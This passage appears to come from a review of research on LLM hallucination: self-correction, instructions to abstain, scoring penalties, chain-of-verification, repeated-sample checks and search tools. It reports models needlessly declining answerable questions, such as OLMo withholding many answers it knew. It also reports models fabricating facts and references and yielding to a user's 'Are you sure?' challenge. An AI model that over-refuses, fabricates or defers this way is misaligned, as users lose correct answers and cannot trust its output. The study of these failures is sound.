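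Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so a model sees few examples in which an assistant makes a mistake and corrects it. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" in eight datasets. The median example had none in the five ordinary datasets, but the medians were 30 and 170 in two large collections of text from reasoning models. Such words also appear in text that corrects nothing, so a fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved on math problems even though more than 98% of those examples were not about math, which suggests that it learned a general habit of reconsidering.

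Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models in the two conditions. When Tsui shifted the activity towards the pattern for a user's error, the models corrected more of their own errors. "Wait" produced almost no shift of this kind, so it probably works differently.

The effect is much smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui presented models' uncorrected mathematical and factual errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims in 2023, but Zhang and colleagues asked it about each one separately. A narrow question such as "Is 13 a factor?" points the model to a possible error that it would have to find by itself in a complete answer. This explains only part of the difference, because the types of error and the models also differed.

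### Models that check without being asked

Some models check their work without being prompted. Although nobody told the reasoning models in Tsui's test to look for a mistake, they had a small blind spot, and some had a negative one, meaning that they corrected their own errors more often than a user's. For several of them, the most common first word after the planted error was a correction word such as "Wait".

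The letter-counting example shows how writing things out helps. DeepSeek-V3, which miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. Kalai and colleagues contrast it with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out in its chain of thought, went through the letters one by one and correctly counted one D. The correct letters it had written became context for the count, just as an early mistake becomes context that misleads a model.

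The comparison does not isolate the effect of checking. The prompt asked for the number with no commentary, so V3 had to answer at once, while R1 could work in its chain of thought first. V3 might have done as well as R1 if it had been free to spell out the word. R1 also did its work before giving an answer, rather than reviewing one it had already given.

Training on problems with checkable answers can lead models to check their work. If responses that revisit a calculation are correct more often, they receive higher rewards, and training makes revisiting more likely. The model can recompute a sum by a different method or substitute a solution back into the equation. With code, it can work through an example step by step or, if it has the tools, run a test and read the error message. These checks can expose a mistake because they produce a result that the first attempt did not use.

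A model has no such second way to reach a recalled fact. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 wrongly said that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. When asked about it separately, GPT-4 confirmed the claim and added the false detail that he had graduated in 1917. Code can contain both kinds of content. A model can trace the logic of a function it has just written, but it has to recall or look up whether a package exists.

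Checking from memory can still reveal that a model's answer changes between attempts. The SimpleQA experiment that compared two answers to each question relied on this. A mismatch can justify answering "I don't know", but it cannot supply the missing fact. The check works best when the second attempt is independent of the first, which it usually isn't inside a chain of thought because the first answer is already in the model's context.

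This may help explain why reasoning models can be good at mathematics and still fabricate facts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two evaluations in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, including on the factual benchmarks SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Those results predate the current generation of models, and reasoning does not always have this effect. GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini both reason before answering, but GPT-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA because it declined to answer far more often. How often a model declines depends on what its training rewarded as well as on how long it reasons.

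A search tool can provide outside information that the model's memory lacks, but unless the system searches automatically, the model must generate a search request instead of starting an ordinary answer. It should be most likely to do so when the question mentions recent events, when a name is unfamiliar, or when its training rewarded searching in similar cases. It should be less likely to search for a paper by a famous author, because the familiar name favours an immediate answer. Chakrabarti's results suggest that in a long answer, a model that searches only when it is uncertain might look up the first doubtful claim but miss the ones that follow, because its uncertainty fades so quickly. These are inferences from how models generate text, and testing them would require agents that have a search tool but no instruction to use it. Coding agents have an advantage because a program that imports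 a nonexistent package fails when run, whether or not the model was uncertain about the name.

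## What instructions to admit ignorance change

Someone who cannot retrain a model can still change its prompt. "Do not make things up", "answer only if you know" and "answer only if you are more than 75% sure" are increasingly precise instructions to fabricate less. They can only change which answers the model withholds, and cannot give it facts it has not learned. Some of the withheld answers would have been correct, so a fall in false answers means little without a count of the correct answers lost.

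### How an instruction could work

An instruction is part of the text that the model continues, so it can make the model more likely to admit ignorance. In the Corran Mill table, "unknown" had a 1% probability in the empty cell. Suppose someone adds a note above the table to write "unknown" wherever there is no reliable figure, and this multiplies the odds of "unknown" by 50 in every cell. The probability in the empty cell rises to 34%. For a town whose population the model has learned well, "unknown" might start at 0.01%, and the same note raises it only to 0.5%.

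The note helps in this example because the model's probabilities already differed between the two towns. If "unknown" also started at 0.01 for figures that the model had learned, the note would make it answer "unknown" for a third of them. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they amplified the components that promote abstention.

An instruction can also make clear whether a guess is acceptable. Guesses are fine in a quiz but not in a reference work, and the question alone may not show which kind of answer the user wants. "Do not make things up" rules out invented answers but doesn't specify what to do instead. "Answer only if you know" sets a condition but leaves unclear how sure the model must be. A stated confidence threshold resolves that, but to follow it the model must estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold.

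### "If you know"

Kalai and colleagues had already included such a condition in their birthday question to DeepSeek-V3, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." The model still gave three false dates. Their question about the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" had the same condition and also drew wrong answers, including some as high as 6 and 7 from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The condition prevented no correct answers in these trials, but it had no visible benefit either.

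Both prompts specify a format for a known answer but none for an unknown one. The required format may have outweighed the condition, as it did when GPT-5.2 had to output an integer for a missing chart. Kalai and colleagues did not ask the same questions without the format, so this explanation is untested.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, had much more success telling models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The test had 50 questions. Ten came with text that answered them, and for the other 40 the text was missing, contradictory or irrelevant. Without the instruction, GPT-4o hallucinated on 30% of all 50 questions, GPT-4o-mini on 38% and GPT-3.5-turbo on 50%. With the instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo hallucinated on 6% and the other two models on none.

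When instructed to admit ignorance, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions, and so gave one fewer correct answer. With so few questions, the true rate of needless refusal could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The task was also easier than recalling a birthday, because the models could look for the answer in the prompt instead of judging their own memory.

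Hintsanen's second test is harder to interpret. The three models received 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no supporting text, and the test treated abstaining as the only right response. None of the models abstained without the instruction. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. But a reply counted as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain", so an ordinary "I don't know" and a true answer from memory both counted as hallucinations. The instruction may have replaced many correct answers with abstentions, which the scoring counts as successes.

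### A stated penalty on SimpleQA

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a larger experiment with more precise instructions. In February 2026 the researchers sent all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first asked the questions with no scoring rule, then added a statement of how answers would be scored, called an open rubric. In three versions of the rubric, they told the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below 50%, 75% or 90%, and that abstaining would earn the same percentage of credit. These thresholds correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. In a fourth version, they set the threshold at zero and told the model never to abstain.

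In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table shows net scores per 100 questions with a penalty of 1. It also includes the two-answer check, in which the system abstains if two attempts at the same question disagree.

| Model | No rule, no check | Rule stated | Check only | Rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
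| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule improved all four scores, though Gemini's only slightly. GPT-5's score rose by 13 points, so its wrong answers fell by 13 points more than its right ones. The score alone does not show how much each changed, but GPT-5 got 50% right when told never to abstain. If it got no more than that right with a penalty, its score of 18 means it got at most 32% wrong, compared with 44% when the prompt contained no rule. The same calculation for Grok 4 gives at most 27% wrong, down from 47%.

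The instruction never to abstain reveals what caution had been costing. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right with no rule and 46% when it had to guess, so its usual caution withheld about nine correct answers per 100 questions. Guessing added at most 24 wrong ones. A separate run with GPT-5-mini gives the full figures:

| GPT-5-mini | No rule stated | Told never to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 21.8% |
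| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 1.5% |

When told to guess instead of abstaining, GPT-5-mini gave about 250 more correct answers and about 2,400 more wrong ones, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Both columns show the same model with the same knowledge, so a hallucination rate depends partly on the prompt.

At the two higher penalties, all four models scored below zero without the two-answer check, which is worse than abstaining on every question. The score can be written as

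score = share answered × (a − t)/(1 − t)

where a is the accuracy on the questions that the model answered and t is the threshold. The score is negative whenever a is below t, however often the model abstains. A model that had to be 75% sure was therefore right less than 75% of the time when it answered, and at the 90% threshold it was right less than 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was already right on 72% of its answers with no rule, so it needed only slightly better selection to reach 75%.

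The paper calls this strong overconfidence. A model that overestimates its chances would produce such scores, but so would one that estimates them fairly well and doesn't compare them properly with the threshold.

The results reported for GPT-5 may belong to GPT-5.2. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, a guide to the code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, and the costs it gives add up to $2,778.56, exactly the total in the paper.

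### What the two-answer check adds

The check doesn't require an instruction to admit ignorance, because a program outside the model abstains when the two answers disagree. If the rubric doesn't allow abstaining, the model picks the better of the two.

The next table shows the gains and losses from the check per 100 questions when the prompt stated no rule. According to the code's guide, the researchers collected these answers once and rescored them at each penalty. The last column applies the same rescoring to the published shares at a penalty of 3, so its values may be off by a few points.

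| Model | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers avoided | Score with a penalty of 3, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | −13 → 34 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | −83 → 0 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | −92 → −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | −53 → −26 |

GPT-5 lost about one correct answer for every four wrong ones it avoided, and Gemini lost one for every two. With a penalty of 9, all four models would still score below zero on these answers. The check also improved scores at every penalty when the prompt stated the rule.

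For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating a penalty of 1 helped about as much as the check and took one query instead of three. Combining the two worked best for all four models, which suggests that the check catches some errors the models would still make with the penalty alone.

Checking whether several answers agree cannot catch an error that the model repeats. Hintsanen tested a related filter that measured agreement between answers, their stability when the question was reworded, and their overlap with the supplied text. It blocked none of the ten answerable questions. But when two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept choosing the same one, and the filter let through seven of ten such answers.

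### When the threshold has no effect

A model may also abstain more because the prompt mentions abstaining, whatever the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated this effect from that of the threshold in small open models. The main set has four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved by its developers at three stages of post-training. The resulting 12 versions answered 500 trivia questions under many wordings. All the thresholds in this table are 75%, and the rates are averages over the 12 versions.

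| Instruction | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Rubric from the SimpleQA experiment, plus a request for a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Rubric from the SimpleQA experiment | 20% |
| Wrong answers lose 3 points, "I don't know" scores 0 | 24% |
| Say "I don't know" if less than 75% sure, with the points for each outcome | 35% |
| "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" | 55% |
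| Rubric, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

The vague instruction to say "I don't know" produced far more abstentions than the precise rubric. Adding the line about "I abstain" had the largest effect. That line both names a reply and restricts the format, and Moon's design cannot fully separate the two effects. Naming the reply is probably the cause, because a request for a few words, which only restricts the format, lowered abstention. We would expect this if the instruction works mainly by making particular words more probable.

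Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had little effect on abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points with the rubric alone. A stricter threshold should never make a model answer more. Yet on 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% for one version, a model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one, which no fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify.

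The models got about 47% of the questions right when they had to answer, but only about 8% with the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 75%. In the second case, they answered 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, this is much better than guessing every time, but only about three points per 100 questions better than never answering. At a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions, including about 155 that it got right when told to guess.

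Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they did not have to estimate it. The prompt showed a model the question, its own answer, this probability and the rubric, and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On Moon's scale, a model that follows the threshold exactly scores 1 and one that ignores it scores 0. The models averaged only 0.037 when deciding about their own answers, and 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer and gave only the numbers.

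A threshold applied outside the model let through more correct answers than the "I abstain" line. Moon had each model rate the answer it gave when told to guess, then converted the ratings into probabilities using questions with known answers. A program withheld every answer whose probability was below the threshold. A 50% threshold released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. Correct answers therefore made up about a third of the total, compared with about 6% with the "I abstain" line. But the conversion depends on the new questions being similar to those used to fit it. When Moon fitted it on one trivia set and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, a 75% threshold did worse than the "I abstain" line.

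Training also gave mixed results. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to answer or decline according to the threshold in the prompt, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an untrained 30% threshold, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Training on four thresholds removed most such reversals. The same method with two thresholds helped Qwen2.5 7B, which scored above zero at an untrained 75% threshold, though Moon ran that test only once.

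These results come from one independent researcher and mostly from small models, so they do not refute the SimpleQA experiment, in which much larger models abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models responded to a stated threshold but did not follow it closely. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. Even a large rise in abstention does not by itself show that a model has compared its chance of being correct with the stated threshold.

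### Short answers and demands for confidence

Other parts of the prompt can weaken an instruction to abstain. In Moon's test, "Keep your reply to a few words" cut abstention from 20% to 9%. "I don't know" is only three words, so it fits the limit. The models may have seen many short questions answered with bare facts, which would make a bare fact the likely continuation.

The effect was much larger in the version of OLMo 3 that Moon had trained to abstain. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered 1% of questions without the line and 93 to 94% when the same line came before the question. The additional answers must have included correct ones as well as wrong ones, since the model had been withholding nearly everything. But a user who wants a short reply has not asked for a lower standard of evidence, so developers can't rely on testing an abstention instruction with only one wording.

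Demands for confidence may have a similar effect. According to the published totals, GPT-4o-mini answered five of the ten unanswerable questions that Hintsanen paired with an instruction to answer confidently, and one of the ten plain unanswerable questions. It answered none of the ten that came with an instruction to abstain. The groups are too small to establish the size of the effect, and they contain different questions. These results also don't show what happens when a user confidently states something false.

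### False details and unanswerable questions

In medicine, the user may supply the false detail. Omar and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models are highly vulnerable to "adversarial hallucination attacks" when they support clinical decisions. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classes the study's prompts as intentional misrepresentation rather than a simulation of real use. Doctors rarely invent a finding to mislead a chatbot, but a mistyped test name or an error copied from an old record could have the same effect.

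An instruction to admit ignorance does not quite fit this situation, because the model may have a lot to say about the rest of the case and must first notice that one detail corresponds to nothing real. A cautionary prompt would probably work better if it asked the model to point out any term or finding it cannot confirm. Such a prompt could also lead the model to question real but rare conditions, so a fair test would need matched cases with true details. Dasu and colleagues included a comparison of this kind in their study of impossible programming requests, and models almost never refused the solvable ones.

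The evidence so far suggests that writing at length before replying does not reliably help reasoning models notice that a question has no answer. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that Moon cites, is subtitled *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*. Song and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning on solvable problems made models much less likely to decline unsolvable ones. An instruction to admit ignorance therefore has to counteract a habit that training has rewarded.

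Counting abstentions is also harder when a model expresses doubt without plainly declining to answer. Moon tested a version of OLMo 3 that its developers had trained with reinforcement learning. A grading model that judged the content of each reply counted 20% as abstentions, but a rule that looked for an admission in the first sentence counted 1%. The counting method could therefore determine whether an instruction looks moderately effective or almost useless.

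## What instructions to check an answer change

Telling a model to admit ignorance can only make it withhold answers, whereas telling it to check its answers might also lead it to correct them. Which errors it finds depends mostly on the information available during the check, and procedures for checking vary widely. In a chat without tools, the model rereads its draft and writes more text using the same parameters. A program around the model can also hide the draft from it, compare several answers to the same question, or look up a claim.

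### Asking a model to review its answer

In early experiments, self-review seemed to raise accuracy considerably. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments ended the review as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has five options, so trying two of the other four at random would correct half of the wrong answers and raise accuracy to 87.9%.

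Huang and colleagues then removed this help. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its context. Each round took two extra calls to the model.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday reasoning | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
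| GPT-3.5, everyday reasoning | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each set, so its loss in mathematics was 13 questions. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer in mathematics, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula that explains how even a careful review can lower accuracy:

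change in accuracy = (1 − a)·r − a·d

Here a is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and d is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. GPT-4's first answers in mathematics were right 95.5% of the time, so a perfect review could raise its accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Making 5% of the right answers wrong would lower accuracy by 4.8 points, more than correcting every wrong answer would add. If half of a model's first answers are right, a review raises accuracy whenever r is greater than d.

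A request to find errors also suggests that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried several wordings on GPT-4 Turbo, which started at 84.0% on everyday reasoning. After one round with a prompt that told it to find the problems if its answer was wrong, it scored 74.5%. With a prompt to verify the answer and explain, it scored 81.5%, and its accuracy in mathematics fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-4 scored 49% both before and after one review. Self-review never raised accuracy, but the HotpotQA result contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that it lowered accuracy in every case.

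Asking "Are you sure?" can add social pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reproduces a challenge from SycEval, a test of whether models give in to users. The challenge reads "I think you are wrong are you sure?" and then demands a concise answer, which leaves little room to work anything out. A model that changes its answer may be deferring to the user. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) ends its challenges with a more neutral question about whether to keep or change the answer.

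Some apparent gains from self-review came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task with required content, a review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt gave fuller instructions than the original request. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the request, the first draft scored 81.8 and the review lowered it to 75.1.

### Self-review in newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five newer models review their answers and found improvements on most tasks. The largest improvements were on SAT puzzles, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. The table compares these puzzles with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The last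 column, calculated from the published shares, gives the proportion of initially right exam answers that the models changed to wrong ones during review.

| Model | SAT puzzles, before → after | Exam, before → after | Right exam answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% |
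| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% |

On the puzzles, no model changed more than about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. On the exam, four of the five models changed more than half, but their scores still rose because they had so few right answers to begin with. Many of those right answers were probably guesses that the models replaced with other guesses during the review. The exam's creators also selected questions that earlier models had failed, so a model's first choice may be wrong unusually often, and switching may help more than it would elsewhere. Only two of the five gains on the exam were statistically significant.

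Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily someone could verify an answer to each task in BBEH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The average gain from review tended to be larger on tasks rated easier to verify (ρ = 0.65). When a task has no defined right answer, a model may revise just for the sake of revising. In Codenames, a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

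Chen and colleagues identify another way a review can seem to correct answers. Suppose a model reaches its length limit on 20 of 100 problems before it states an answer, so the grading program counts all 20 as wrong. If the review gives the model another chance to finish and it gets 15 of them right, accuracy rises by 15 points, although the model has not changed any of its answers.

Chen and colleagues separated answers that changed from answers that the grading program could read only before or only after the review. In models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, changed answers had almost no net effect on accuracy. Models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed their answers more often, frequently for the worse. In two much larger models, accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points after review, but changed answers contributed exactly zero in all five comparisons. Chen and colleagues caution that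 this last test was small.

They also forced the models to answer from the reasoning they had already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the effect of changed answers, so missing answers explain most of the gap. Stav and colleagues only distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so missing answers could also explain some of their gains.

Other results on newer models are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that modern models are increasingly able to correct themselves, with smaller gains in each further round. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. Both could be true, because the errors a strong model still makes may be harder to correct. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models gained an average of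 4.4% from hints they wrote for themselves, and reasoning models gained no more than others. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) found that existing review methods often turned right answers into wrong ones, in tests that included the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a survey that found no fair demonstration of models correcting themselves on general tasks without outside feedback, except where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Stav and colleagues' results on SAT puzzles fit that exception. Checking an invented reference falls outside it, because a model without tools can check the reference's format and consistency but has nothing to compare the title with.

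### Separate questions and a hidden draft

When a model reviews its answer in the same conversation, the answer also stays in the model's own message. Self-Correction Bench found that models correct fewer errors there than in a user's message. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposes starting a new session and presenting the draft as outside text. But the reviewer still reads the draft and may repeat its claims.

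Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed a procedure that can hide the draft while the model checks its facts. One of their examples is a request for politicians born in New York. The same model carries out all four steps:

1. It writes a draft, which lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others.
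2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test its claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers these questions. Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston, while Trump was born in New York.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a revised list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass with the draft in its context. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions together without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, so that neither the draft nor the other answers can influence it. The factor+revise version adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares its answer with the draft.

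The experiments used Llama 65B, a base model, on several tasks. In one, the model answered 56 questions by listing people of a given profession who were born in a given city. In another, it wrote biographies, and an automatic fact-checker with access to documents scored them by the share of stated facts it could support.

| Method | Listed people who were right | Biography facts supported |
|---|---|---|
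| Draft only | 17% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 63.7% |
| Factor+revise | not tested | 71.4% |

Every version that hid the draft did better than the joint one, which supports the explanation that a model repeats errors in its context. A user who asks for a draft, check questions, answers and a revision in a single message gets something close to the joint version. The user has to put the check questions in a new chat to hide the draft.

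The revision also removed correct content. Across the 56 list questions, the two-step version cut wrong names from about 165 to 38 and right ones from about 33 to 21. That is a loss of more than a third of the right names, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small. The biographies lost much less correct content. On average, the unsupported facts in each one fell from roughly 7.3 to 3.5, and the supported facts from 9.3 to 8.8.

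The method helps partly because a narrow question can bring out a fact that the first request did not. Only about 17% of the names in the draft lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. A request for New York politicians makes Clinton a likely name because she represented the state in the Senate, while a question about her birthplace depends on a widely documented fact. Open check questions worked better than yes-or-no questions. In examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

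Even if the model never learned a fact, a separate question can expose an invented answer, because the second answer will often differ from the first. The check fails if the model makes the same mistake twice. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this problem in engineering, where the model may confirm a wrong answer because it draws on the same knowledge to answer and to check. The paper proposes adding outside documents.

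Hiding the draft takes more computation. With n check questions, the factor+revise version needs one call to write the draft, one to plan the questions, n to answer them, n to compare the answers and one to revise the draft. A biography with 12 questions takes 27 calls instead of one, although many can run at the same time.

Current models make fewer mistakes than the 2023 model in these experiments, so the method has fewer to remove. Stav et al. and Chen et al. had newer models review whole answers with the draft visible, so their results don't show whether asking separate questions still helps.

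### Comparing repeated answers

A program can also detect unsupported statements by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) does this without a database or access to the model's internal activity. As *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) explains, it samples further responses to the same prompt and scores how consistent they are with the main response. It can compare the wording, for instance, or ask questions about the main response and check whether the samples give the same answers.

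Semantic entropy, which Chakrabarti used to study long answers, sorts the samples into groups by meaning, so that "1887" and "It opened in 1887" count as the same answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of samples in each group, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The result is zero when all samples agree and rises as they spread over more groups. In a made-up example, a program asks a model when the bridge at Corran Mill opened, which was in 1887, and then samples ten more answers.

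| What the model learned | First answer | Ten more answers | Disagree with the first | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right year | 1887 | 1887 ten times | 0% | 0 |
| Nothing about the bridge | 1891 | 1891 three times, 1902 and 1874 twice each, three other years once each | 70% | 1.70 |
| A wrong year | 1878 | 1878 nine times, 1887 once | 10% | 0.33 |

A program that flags answers with an entropy above 1 would catch the invented year in the second row but accept the wrong year in the third, where the right year appears only once. Both measures describe how concentrated the model's answers are. This helps detect guesses, because a model that has learned nothing about the bridge has no basis for repeatedly giving the same year. But neither measure shows whether a firmly learned answer is true.

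Many fabrications, such as invented references, tend to differ from one attempt to the next, so comparing repeated answers works well for catching them. It works less well for invented package names, because the same false name often comes back. Common misconceptions and strong associations, such as the one between Barack Obama and Chicago, can also produce the same error every time. At a temperature near zero, even guesses repeat, so agreement is little evidence that an answer is correct.

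*SelfCheckGPT* was tested on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. It detected false statements better than several alternatives, including some that used token probabilities. The most accurate version, which prompts a language model to make the comparisons, required a lot of computation. Comparing each of 10 sentences with each of 20 samples takes 200 comparisons for a single passage. The method also gives one score to a whole sentence, which may contain both a real author and an invented date. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) avoids this by breaking the text into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object.

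When answers are short, the program can choose the most common one instead of only flagging disagreement. Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with a single answer to 82.5% with a vote among three answers and 88.2% with a vote among nine. When three copies of the model debated their answers over two rounds, using nine responses in total, accuracy reached only 83.0%. A review should therefore have to beat a vote that uses the same number of calls. Stav and colleagues did not make that comparison. The two-answer check on SimpleQA applied the same idea to factual questions, but it abstained when the answers disagreed, because a vote among guesses only picks the most popular guess.

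### Search, databases and running code

A search can supply a fact that the model never learned, which nearly solves the problem on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. The paper's own benchmark, also called HalluHard, is designed to be harder. It has 950 opening questions, each followed by two more from a second language model, and the prompts tell the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims.

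Outside programming, an automated judge extracts individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. In programming, it checks each response as a whole for nonexistent packages, functions and options.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
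|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate, almost entirely because its rates fell in research and medicine. The small increases for Claude in programming and GPT-5.2 in law could be due to chance. More reasoning did not replace search. On legal cases, raising Claude's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its rate only from 46.2% to 44.8%.

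The comparison measures the effect of having a search tool, not of an instruction to check. The models could search while writing, but nobody asked them to review a finished answer. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first response also appeared again in later responses in the same conversation.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of error separately. The last row of the table is calculated by subtracting their figures for wrong references from those for all hallucinated claims.

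| Share of claims about research | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content not supported | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Correct reference, but content not supported | about 45% | about 23% | about 47% | about 46% |

The last row is the most informative, because the second row includes most of the errors in the first (a nonexistent paper cannot support a claim). Search removed most of the wrong references for both models. In Claude's answers, it also halved the share of claims that cited a real source that did not support them, but it barely changed that share in GPT-5.2's.

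A model can cite a real paper for a fabricated claim because finding a paper takes much less information than describing it. Titles and authors appear in indexes, reference lists and search results, but a sample size or a secondary finding may appear only in the full text. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that has only a paper's title and a few lines of its text can still supply a detail typical of such papers. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but describes the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although its creators required answers that do not change over time.

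The difference between the two models may also come from the sources they cited. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so GPT-5.2 may have relied more often on texts it could not open.

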